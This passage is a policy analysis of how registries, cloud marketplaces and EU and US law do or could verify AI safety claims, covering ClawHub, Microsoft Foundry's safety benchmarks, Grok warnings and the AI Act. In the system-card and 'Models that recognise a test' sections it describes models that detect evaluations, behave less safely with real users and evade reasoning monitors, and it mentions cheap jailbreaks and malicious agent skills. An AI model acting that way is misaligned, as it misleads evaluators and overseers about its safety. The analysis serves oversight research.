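Koc and colleagues argue that running skills in an isolated environment and recording what the agent does would give the most accurate picture, but would be difficult for a whole registry. Giving each skill a realistic task and any accounts it needs would be a bigger obstacle than computer time. Running 84,560 skills for five minutes each would take about three days on 100 machines, though the language model would add to the cost. A clean result would also apply only to the task, model and permissions used in the test.

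Users and their employers can limit what an agent may do on their machines. ClawHub can't, because it distributes skills but doesn't run the agents.

### What ClawHub gains and loses

ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days between March and June 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang. By May, though, the number of new skills had fallen to a fraction of its March peak. Operators of open registries want them to grow, so this slowdown gives ClawHub's operators more reason to keep publishers happy.

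False alarms drive publishers away from ClawHub. Someone whose legitimate skill carries a warning may lose users and can easily publish elsewhere. One rival, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files and runs no scanner, according to Yang and colleagues.

ClawHub loses users' trust when it misses malware, and scanning hasn't ended the problem. In June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch of malicious skills on ClawHub, including two that stole data from Macs. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) reported that a fake copy of a popular skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was still on another registry, skills.sh, in late November after passing three security scans. However, users lose their passwords whether or not the theft becomes known, while the registry is harmed only if people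 hear about it and blame the registry.

ClawHub's three ratings are a compromise between these risks. Under the rules it announced in February, it blocks skills rated malicious but leaves those rated suspicious available with a warning. A warning harms an honest publisher less than removal would, and it lets users decide for themselves. But ClawScan rated more than a third of all skills suspicious, and users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them.

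ClawHub deserves credit for publishing its scan results, which Apple has not done with its audits of privacy labels. Without those results, outsiders couldn't have measured most of these errors. ClawHub could also have people check a random sample of skills and publish the scanners' error rates. Checking 300 skills at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Koc and colleagues describe a set of human-checked skills as the natural next step but don't commit to producing one.

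Outside researchers also depend on ClawHub to keep its data available. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of skill files went offline and the text of users' comments disappeared from the site. They drew their sample of 276 skills from a copy of the archive they had saved in March.

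## Microsoft's safety tests of models in its cloud catalogue

Unlike ClawHub, which distributes skills but never observes agents using them, a cloud marketplace usually runs the model itself, bills customers for each use and can test the model at any time. Microsoft Foundry, the model catalogue on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, also publishes some of its test results.

In Foundry, Microsoft either hosts a model and charges customers by the token, or loads the weights onto virtual machines that customers pay for by the hour. In both cases the weights are on machines that Microsoft runs, so Microsoft, unlike an app store, could tell if the model changed.

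Microsoft can also add safeguards to the models it hosts. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it added a safety prompt that customers can't disable. Its content filters are on by default for the language models it hosts, but customers can switch them off. Two businesses that use the same model may therefore have different safeguards, and both sets may differ from those the developer's system card describes.

### The models Microsoft reviews and the ones it doesn't

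The catalogue grew from about 1,800 models in 2024 to more than 10,000 by May 2025, according to *Azure AI Foundry Models* (Moneypenny, 2025). In November 2026 Microsoft advertised more than 11,000. It divides the models into two classes.

The smaller class, models "sold directly by Azure", includes all of Azure's OpenAI models and selected models from other companies, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Microsoft sells these under its own terms and reviews them under its internal Responsible AI standard. In its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft says its pre-release reviews covered every flagship model added to its OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, with separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency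 report*.

The much larger class of models comes from "partners and community". Microsoft lists these as "Non-Microsoft Products", and their developers typically validate them. Microsoft says they "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and names Anthropic's models as an example.

In June 2026, Microsoft told businesses that Anthropic's Claude in Foundry gave them "the production path" they had been asking for, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). A customer who read that could easily assume that Microsoft had tested Claude's safety. In an answer about billing on its support forum, Microsoft confirmed that the catalogue shows the two classes of model side by side, with no "Marketplace" badge to distinguish them, although customers can filter for models sold directly.

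Microsoft divides the models by who sells them, not by how dangerous they are. Claude has a long system card and does well on outside safety tests, but it is in the same class as models that volunteers uploaded to Hugging Face.

### The three tests on the safety leaderboard

Microsoft added safety scores to its model leaderboard in June 2025. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, presented them as a way for customers to weigh safety alongside quality, cost and speed. The scores come from three public benchmarks, which Microsoft was running as follows in April 2026:

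| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Microsoft's content filters | Safer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Respond to requests for harmful or copyrighted content | Off | Fewer harmful answers |
| ToxiGen | Recognise hateful statements about 13 minority groups | Off | Not a direct measure |
| WMDP | Answer questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | On | Fewer correct answers |

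HarmBench is the only one of the three tests that measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Microsoft uses only HarmBench to rank models by overall safety. The requests cover topics such as hacking, chemical weapons, harassment and disinformation. An automated grader classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the share of harmful answers is called the "attack success rate".

That name is misleading because Microsoft sends each request directly, without using any attacks. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. A low rate on Foundry therefore shows that a model refuses people who ask openly for something harmful. It is very weak evidence that the model refuses people who disguise the request or keep trying.

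ToxiGen measures how well a model detects hate speech, which is useful for a business that wants an AI moderator. A model could score well on this test and still write hate speech when asked.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures knowledge. A capable model that knows a lot of chemistry will score worse than a weak one, even if it refuses every request for help with a weapon. Microsoft leaves its filters on for this test, but this probably makes little difference because they look for violence, sex, self-harm and hate rather than the three subjects WMDP covers.

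Microsoft acknowledges some of these weaknesses. It warns that no single benchmark can represent a system's full safety and that the results can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. But its training course *Select models using benchmarks* states that safety metrics "ensure models don't generate harmful, biased, or inappropriate content", which no metric can do.

### How many of the 11,000 models have a score

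Microsoft says its own test results are available for "select models", but not how many. Its leaderboard covers only general-purpose text models, and Microsoft gives priority to those it sells directly. The independent tester Artificial Analysis tracks 74 models on Azure, according to its page *Microsoft Azure*. If Microsoft had tested that many, its results would cover less than 1% of the catalogue, though probably a large share of what customers use.

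A model's page may also show results that its developer reported, so customers need to check who reported each result.

Cost can't explain why so many models lack a score. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so 500-token replies would total 200,000 tokens. These would cost $5.50 even at the $27.50 per million tokens that Microsoft charged for Grok 4 in 2025, or $55 for a reasoning model that writes ten times as much. At those prices, testing 11,000 models would cost about $60,000 to $600,000, plus grading and staff time. As on Hugging Face, many of the models aren't chatbots and wouldn't need this test.

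### What a good score says about a developer's claim

A perfect score on HarmBench's 400 prompts wouldn't confirm a system card's claim that a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. A model that complied with one harmful request in 200 would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time.

Suppose Microsoft finds 20 harmful answers. The developer's claim would look doubtful, but the developer could give the usual reply that its own requests were different. It could also say that it tested the model with its filters on, while Microsoft switched them off. To check the claim, Microsoft would have to repeat the developer's test with the same prompts and settings. The leaderboard instead gives customers a useful separate measurement of roughly the same thing.

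HarmBench is better at exposing weak models than at ranking strong ones. Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated, meaning that the best models score too well to be told apart. But weaker models still stood out in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from Stanford researchers, who also sent the requests directly. On a scale where 1 is safest, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and Grok 4 scored 0.40.

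Even a strong score is little evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker. Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that HarmBench and similar tests understate the risk because they give the attacker only one message. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on attempts to break the safeguards of four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Microsoft could afford to run this kind of test on every important model it sells.

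### Security scans and DeepSeek R1

Microsoft also scans what it calls its "highest-visibility" models before release. In a March 2025 post, Microsoft described four checks:

- a search for malware hidden in the model's files
- a search for known and new security flaws
- a search for backdoors, such as code that secretly contacts another computer
- an inspection of the model's layers and numbers for signs of tampering

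Customers can read on a model's page that it has been through these scans. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system. At the time, customers could not learn about this extra work from the model's page.

The scans protect customers' computers from the model. Like Hugging Face's malware scans, they don't check the model's answers or its model card. Microsoft admits that no scan can catch everything and advises customers to rely above all on their trust in the developer. That advice is sensible for software, but it leaves customers who wanted verification relying on the developer's word.

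The review of R1 was also unusually fast. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed to get the model tested and onto Azure quickly, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which relays reporting by The Verge. The review may still have been thorough, since a large team can do a lot in a short time. But outsiders can't judge, because Microsoft hasn't published what the team found.

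### What Microsoft did before it sold Grok 4

Microsoft was slower with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Çıtak describes red-team findings that were reportedly "ugly". Microsoft offered the model only to a few customers in a private preview in August, then opened it to everyone in September. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft says it spent a month working with xAI on the model's safety and put it through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks".

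Microsoft then warned in its sales listing for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), that its evaluations had found it "less aligned" than other models Microsoft sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

A year later, Microsoft gave a stronger warning about a newer version. In its *grok-4.3* listing, it calls the model "less safe" and requires customers to use both a safety prompt and Microsoft's content filter. It adds that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

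The listing also directs customers to a chart that shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for Grok 4.3. If Microsoft's method hasn't changed since April, the chart uses HarmBench requests without any attacks. That would mean Grok complied with harmful requests that were asked plainly, which is worse than complying only when attacked.

These warnings are the clearest example covered so far of a gatekeeper testing another company's AI model and telling customers about a bad result. But Microsoft compared Grok with other models, not with xAI's claims about it, so customers learn that Grok is riskier than its rivals without learning whether xAI described it honestly. For details of Grok's safety tests, the listing refers them to xAI's own model card.

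Neither a bad review nor missing documentation kept Grok out of the catalogue. In Microsoft's *Grok-4.20 Reasoning* listing, some fields contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information. The listing would fail even a check that the information is present. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and Microsoft also offers that model directly, according to its *grok-4.6* page.

### Ten claims from system cards

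System cards contain many claims that the leaderboard doesn't cover. The table below sorts ten of them by what a cloud provider would need in order to check them. The first five concern results or descriptions in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The next two come from OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The last three are typical of frontier labs' cards.

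| Claim | What would check it |
|---|---|
| The score on DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research | API access |
| The score on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure | API access |
| The result of a self-harm test | API access and the developer's prompts |
| The score on KernelBenchInternal, apparently an in-house programming test | API access and the developer's tasks |
| How the company developed and trained the model | The developer's records |
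| The model shows more signs of knowing that it is being tested | The weights, or the model's full reasoning |
| In some tests, the model is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning | The weights or full reasoning, and the monitors |
| The product's filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons | API access to the same product |
| The model on sale is the one the company tested | The weights |
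| Outside experts tested the model before release | The developer's records |

Any cloud could check the two public scores cheaply, and doing so would be useful. On 17 August, five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected several results in it, including those for self-harm and MASK. A cloud that had rerun MASK might have noticed the problem before xAI did.

A cloud provider can also check the claim about filters with only API access, but it has to test the same product the developer tested. If the developer tested its own chatbot, a test on Foundry, where Microsoft's filters may be on or off, doesn't show whether the claim is true.

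For the self-harm and programming tests, the developer would have to hand over its prompts or tasks. It could do so under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep them out of other companies' training data.

Clouds have their biggest advantage over app stores in checking claims that require access to a model's weights. If the developer supplied a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a cloud could check within minutes that the model on sale is the same one. Reading a model's full reasoning is harder to arrange. Customers often see only a summary, while the company that runs the model could in principle record everything. But holding a developer's weights doesn't give Microsoft permission to study them, and its contract may forbid it.

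A cloud provider has no such advantage in checking the claims about training and outside experts. Checking those claims requires auditing records, which is a job for outside auditors.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra matters for every behavioural test in the table. A model may write in its reasoning that a request looks like part of an evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model would act differently with a real customer, but if it does behave less safely with customers, its test scores will overstate its safety.

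Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the bad requests it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 80% of the bad requests in a benchmark as tests, its overall rate of harmful answers on the benchmark will be 2.8%. If it classifies only 5% of customers' bad requests as tests, its rate on those requests will be about 9.6%, more than three times as high. The developer could honestly report the 2.8%, and Microsoft could repeat the test and get the same number.

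HarmBench is especially easy to recognise as a test. Its prompts are public, so they may be in a model's training data, and few real customers ask so bluntly for instructions to build a weapon.

The problem mostly makes good scores less reliable. A model that gives harmful answers even when it suspects it is being tested is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't, so Microsoft's warnings about Grok are still credible.

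Microsoft could make its tests harder to spot by sending requests through ordinary-looking business accounts and hiding the harmful ones in long, routine office tasks. It could also study real traffic to learn what customers' requests look like, but it would need customers' permission first because it promises to protect their prompts and answers as it protects their emails and documents.

### What Amazon and Google ask for

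Amazon opened a section for AI agents in its AWS Marketplace in 2025. Kurakundi and Ho's *AWS Partner Guide to AI Agents and Tools in AWS Marketplace* advises sellers to choose the right category, describe the agent clearly, link to documentation, have Amazon validate the design if they want help with sales, and offer a free trial. None of these steps involves a safety test. The guide is only advice, and Amazon's binding rules for sellers may require more.

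How much Amazon could test depends on how the seller delivers the agent. Some sellers run the agent on their own systems and offer it through an API, so Amazon could only send it test requests. Others supply a package that runs on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could inspect the package.

Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page lists the model's general availability date (21 August 2026, nine days after xAI first published its card), accepted inputs, regions and request limits. It links to a model card but has no warning like the one Microsoft attached to Grok 4.3. Google may have run tests that it hasn't published. A business comparing the two clouds would learn more about Grok's safety from Microsoft, but Microsoft's warning also gives the business a reason to think worse of Microsoft's product.

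### Microsoft as seller, investor and rival

Microsoft has a commercial interest in most of the models it might judge. It has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* notes. It also partners with Anthropic, and it advertised Azure as the only cloud with both Claude and GPT when Claude was added to Foundry. Microsoft sells its own models alongside theirs.

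These interests could lead Microsoft to go easy on a partner or be hard on a partner's rival. Its harshest public warnings are about xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, but they don't seem to be the result of bias, because two groups that don't sell rival models also found problems with xAI's models. Grok 4 had the lowest HarmBench score of the six models that the Stanford researchers tested, and FAR.AI found a weakness in Grok 4.5 that cost only $24 to exploit.

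Leniency towards partners is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't see a warning that Microsoft decided not to write. Microsoft's marketing adds to the concern. Its announcement that GPT-6.2 had come to Foundry in November 2026 opened with Foundry tests that showed higher accuracy and a lower cost per task (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also leaves Claude in the class of models it doesn't evaluate, so it never has to publish a safety finding, good or bad, about a partner's most popular product.

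Microsoft also earns money each time a customer uses Grok. Removing the model would end that income and weaken Microsoft's claim to offer the widest choice, while a warning does the company much less harm. Microsoft may even earn a little from the content filter it sells, which Grok's customers have to use, though the price it announced for Grok 4 included the filter.

Business customers, however, want safety information. Foundry has users at more than 80,000 companies, many of which could face lawsuits or trouble with regulators if a chatbot harmed someone. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, which relays a Financial Times report, quotes Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Sarah Bird, as saying the ranking would let people "directly shop and understand" what models can do. Microsoft now sells products to meet this demand, and *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe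 and Compliant?* (2026) announced tools that let companies run test attacks on their own agents and check that their safety controls are in place.

Microsoft faces much stronger demand for safety evidence than Apple faces over privacy labels. A person who downloads a free game rarely reads the label, but a bank that spends millions on AI can ask its supplier for evidence and switch suppliers if it isn't satisfied. The bank also has staff who can repeat the tests, and Microsoft gives them tools to run safety benchmarks on the models they deploy. Still, Microsoft can satisfy most of these customers by selling them testing tools and telling them, as it does for every model, that they are responsible for choosing a suitable one. If large customers asked Microsoft to review Claude's safety before they bought it, doing so would be in Microsoft's interest.

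## The EU's duties for distributors and online marketplaces

No EU or US law appears to require Microsoft to test Claude's safety before selling it, but EU law places some duties on companies that pass on other people's products. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require importers and distributors to confirm that certain AI systems have the necessary documentation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, already requires marketplaces to identify their traders.

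### The papers that importers and distributors check

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices (listed in Annex I of the Act). Others are standalone systems used for sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit (Annex III). The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must assess the system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it meets them, and attach the CE marking, which is also found on toys and phone chargers.

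An importer is a company in the EU that places a system on the EU market under the name of a company from outside it. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, an importer must first verify four things:

- The provider has carried out the required assessment.
- The provider has drawn up the technical documentation.
- The system has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions for use.
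- The provider has appointed a representative in the EU.

A distributor is any company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes the system available in the EU. It has less to check than an importer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* requires it to check for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions. It must also verify that the provider and importer have put their names and contact details on the system or its documents, and that the provider has a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

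These are nearly all presence checks. An importer has to confirm that an assessment took place, but not that the provider reached the right answer. Only the quality management system could require more, since a distributor can't see the provider's internal procedures on a product page. In practice, the distributor will probably ask for a certificate or accept the provider's word.

Importers and distributors must stop supplying a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. For importers, the Act specifically applies this duty to falsified systems and systems with falsified documents. A distributor that has already supplied a non-compliant system must fix, withdraw or recall it, or make sure someone else does. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the distributor must tell the authorities immediately.

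But the distributor's duty depends on "the information in its possession". Like California's rule for model hubs, this favours companies that never run a test, since they can more easily say they had no reason for doubt.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, an importer, distributor or provider that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A cloud company with a turnover of €200 billion could owe up to €6 billion. For small companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €5 million could owe at most €150,000. A distributor risks a fine for listing a system without a CE marking, but not simply because a properly marked system turned out to be unsafe.

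### Later dates and a new ban

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include AI used in employment, and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so providers don't yet have agreed ways to show that a system is accurate or robust enough.

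A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can also keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. In 2028 a marketplace could therefore list two similar hiring tools, one with a CE marking and one without, and both could be legal. To tell whether the unmarked tool needs a marking, the marketplace would have to know when it was first sold and how much its design has changed since.

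The 2026 regulation also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers both systems intended for this purpose and those where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Most of the face-swap apps that researchers tested in the Apple and Google stores would probably fall under the second part. However, the duty to add safeguards falls on the app's developer, and the regulation places no equivalent duty on the store.

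### Whether a gatekeeper counts as a distributor

On a plain reading, an app store could be a distributor. The Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Actors* that making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. An online offer counts if it targets users in the EU, which depends on factors such as the languages and payment methods offered. RTR doesn't say whether app stores, model hubs or clouds are distributors.

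Gorwa and Veale accept that model marketplaces "might ostensibly be 'distributors'" but think this reading would put the AI Act in "head-on collision" with the law on intermediaries. Under the DSA, a company that hosts other people's material isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The AI Act leaves that protection in place. If every store had to check every high-risk system in advance, the protection would be much weaker.

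The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is clearer on this point. According to the text in Prighter's *Recital 78*, a marketplace that also distributes a particular product itself is a distributor of that product. This implies that hosting someone else's offer isn't enough to make a marketplace a distributor. A court might well read the AI Act the same way, but it isn't required to.

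The Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these may settle the question. The law firm Covington reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on labelling AI-generated content, platforms that only pass on other people's content are not "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use an AI system. Labelling is a different duty, but the draft suggests the Commission is somewhat reluctant to regulate companies for what they only pass on.

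The answer may also differ between gatekeepers:

- **App stores** have a reasonable claim to be hosts, because developers write the listings and upload the apps. But Apple and Google also review every app and handle many of the payments.
- **Model hubs** mostly escape. The definition of a distributor covers AI systems, while hubs mainly hold models, which need other software around them to become a system. The Act also exempts many openly licensed systems unless they are high-risk.
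- **Cloud marketplaces** look most like distributors when they sell a product under their own terms, as Microsoft does with the models it sells directly.

But those models are mostly general-purpose ones, such as GPT and Grok. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system by itself, so it has no CE marking for a cloud marketplace to check. The Act puts separate duties on the developers of such models, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for harmonised standards for them.

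Cloud customers never download the product, which might also matter. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software run remotely usually falls outside that law. But the AI Act defines supply more broadly, and its introduction mentions APIs as one way to place a model on the market, so a cloud marketplace shouldn't count on the same exemption.

A gatekeeper can easily take on far more responsibility by accident. RTR notes that a distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system. So does a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

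### What marketplaces must check under the Digital Services Act

Article 30 of the DSA covers platforms where consumers can buy from traders. Before a trader can offer anything, the platform must collect the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account, identity document and any trade-register number. The trader must also promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law. The platform must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, for example by checking official databases or asking for documents. It must suspend traders who don't correct mistakes.

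Apple's enforcement shows that a simple requirement like this can be effective. In February 2025, Apple removed apps from its EU stores if their developers hadn't declared whether they were traders or hadn't supplied the required contact details. The analytics firm Appfigures counted about 135,000 removals within days. Apple could have removed apps that lacked a privacy label just as easily.

Article 31 of the DSA requires the platform's forms to let traders identify the product and enter any labels and markings that EU safety law requires. Before the product goes on sale, the platform must make best efforts to assess whether the trader has supplied this information. For a high-risk AI system sold to consumers, the information would presumably include the CE marking, so the DSA may require the store to check whether the marking has been supplied, even if the store isn't a distributor under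 the AI Act.

The article also requires random checks, but only reasonable efforts to find out whether official, free and machine-readable databases already list a product as illegal. The law firm Allen & Overy makes this sound more demanding than it is by describing the checks as covering the "potential illegality" of what traders offer. A store could run the checks with a short program, which would catch an AI toy that a regulator had recalled but not one that no regulator had examined.

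If a platform learns that a trader sold an illegal product, the platform must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months. These marketplace duties don't apply to the smallest companies or to sales to businesses, which make up most of what cloud marketplaces sell. Free models that hobbyists upload to a model hub probably aren't covered either, because the hobbyists aren't traders.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Apple's and Google's app stores, have stricter duties. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Gorwa and Veale expect model hubs to fall below that threshold, since even GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million EU users in 2023.

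### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what they host or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A law that made Hugging Face test every uploaded model for illegal output could well break this rule. A duty to check a specific form before listing a specific product is much easier to defend.

The article doesn't stop a platform from testing products voluntarily, and under Article 7 a platform doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates in good faith. Lawyers may still advise caution. *Online Marketplaces in the Digital Services Act* describes one view that more control over offers, for instance through verifying quality or setting prices, weakens a platform's claim to be a mere intermediary, and an opposing view that the platform remains one. A platform that worries about the first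 view has a legal reason to verify less.

The Commission's early cases against marketplaces concerned physical goods. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, including on the traceability of traders, and provisionally found that the company had not done enough about illegal products. In July 2025 it provisionally found that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site, partly because test purchases had found unsafe baby toys and small electronics. In both cases the alleged failure was in the company's general system for dealing with illegal products, and neither case addressed how far a store must go to check a technical claim about software.

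Gorwa and Veale point out that the EU's general product safety rules also allow authorities to order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate. A model hub may therefore have to remove a dangerous AI system even if the hub had no duty to examine it.

### A hiring tool sold through a cloud marketplace

Suppose a company in Toronto makes a tool that ranks job applicants, launches it in 2028 and sells it to a German supermarket chain through an American cloud provider's marketplace. The company declares that the tool treats men and women equally, but it gives women lower scores than men with the same CV.

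| Who | What the law asks of them | Would it reveal the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Assess the tool, sign the declaration, attach the CE marking | Only if it tests for this and reports honestly |
| The importer, if there is one | Confirm the assessment, documents, marking and EU representative | No |
| The cloud, if it is a distributor | Confirm the marking, declaration, instructions, names and quality management system | No |
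| The supermarket | Follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the tool, watch for problems | Perhaps, after many applications |
| The national authority | It can demand documents and training data | Yes, if it investigates |

The developer assesses its own system. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that can currently involve an outside assessor. There may be no importer either, because the developer might contract directly with the supermarket. RTR notes that selling online lets providers cut out parts of the traditional supply chain. The DSA's marketplace rules don't help, because the supermarket isn't a consumer.

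A false declaration passes whether or not the cloud marketplace counts as a distributor. If it does, it will check some documents, but the developer wrote them. Otherwise, nobody between the developer and the employer has to check anything.

A behavioural test would be much more useful. The cloud marketplace could send the tool 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores. This would take perhaps a day of someone's time. The AI Act doesn't require this test, and a bad result would oblige a marketplace that counts as a distributor to stop selling the tool until the developer fixed it.

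### Letting someone else check the facts

A gatekeeper could instead check a certificate from an independent expert who has assessed the product. EU product law already works this way for some goods, using notified bodies, which are organisations that a government has approved to assess a type of product. If the developer of a face-recognition system uses a notified body, the importer has to keep a copy of the certificate for ten years.

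Checking a certificate is easy and is the kind of task stores do well. If the auditor signs the certificate digitally, a program can confirm within a second that it is genuine and still valid. The certificate would need to name the exact version and claims that the auditor examined, or it would mislead users, as Google's badge for security reviews can. A store could use a digital fingerprint to match a downloadable model to its certificate, but only the company running a model behind an API could do this for that model.

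This arrangement leaves the difficult checks to the auditor, who can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP hid the evidence before announced visits. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants, which carried the CE marking that a clinic would have looked for. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the implants or read business records, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong.

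Auditors' access is therefore the main thing to get right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to see internal information, because a developer could otherwise choose what the auditors see. But companies worry that their models and trade secrets will leak, and an auditor with broad access becomes an attractive target for hackers. Audits on the company's own premises and computers would reduce this risk, though they would also let the company watch what the auditors do.

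Payment affects how honest auditors are. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor loses customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than AI safety, but the remedy isn't specific to pollution. App stores and clouds could collect a fee from developers, pay it into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

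Staff are probably the tightest limit. Suppose ten frontier developers each release four important models a year, and each audit takes five experts three months. That comes to 600 person-months a year, or 50 full-time auditors. Fifty people isn't many, but they need to understand frontier models well, and the companies they would audit can offer them much higher salaries. Hugging Face hosts far too many models to audit this way, so certificates there make sense only for the most popular or dangerous ones.

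### How US law differs

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's duties for distributors and relies more on punishing false statements afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims about AI. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53%. A regulator can therefore use the same behavioural tests as a gatekeeper, but it handles only a few cases.

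Certifiers also face legal risk. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck the sites every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An app store that promised to verify safety claims and didn't would face a similar risk. It is safer for a store to say plainly that it has verified nothing, which is another reason for disclaimers like the one on Apple's early privacy labels.

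Section 230, a US federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people write, which makes it hard to sue a store over a developer's false description. The law doesn't protect the store's own statements, and whether it covers the store's other activities, such as processing payments, is more disputed.

US state laws on frontier AI target developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law requires cloud providers or model hubs to check what developers publish. California's transparency rules for AI-generated content will cover model hubs, but those rules concern labels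 in a system's output, not the system's safety.

The main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 also focus on developers. If one of them let the government block a dangerous model, a cloud marketplace would presumably have to stop selling it, which would be much less demanding than checking whether the model's system card is true.

### Should gatekeepers be liable for false disclosures?

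In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argues that holding a third party liable for someone else's misconduct makes sense when punishing the wrongdoer doesn't deter enough of it, the third party has too little reason of its own to step in, and it can detect and prevent the misconduct reliably at a reasonable cost.

App stores meet most of these conditions for simple claims. Regulators can't pursue hundreds of thousands of small developers, many of them abroad. Stores earn commissions and get little credit for finding errors. They can test whether an app sends a phone's location or undresses a person in a photo, but they can't see training data or a lab's internal procedures, so they fail the last condition for claims about those.

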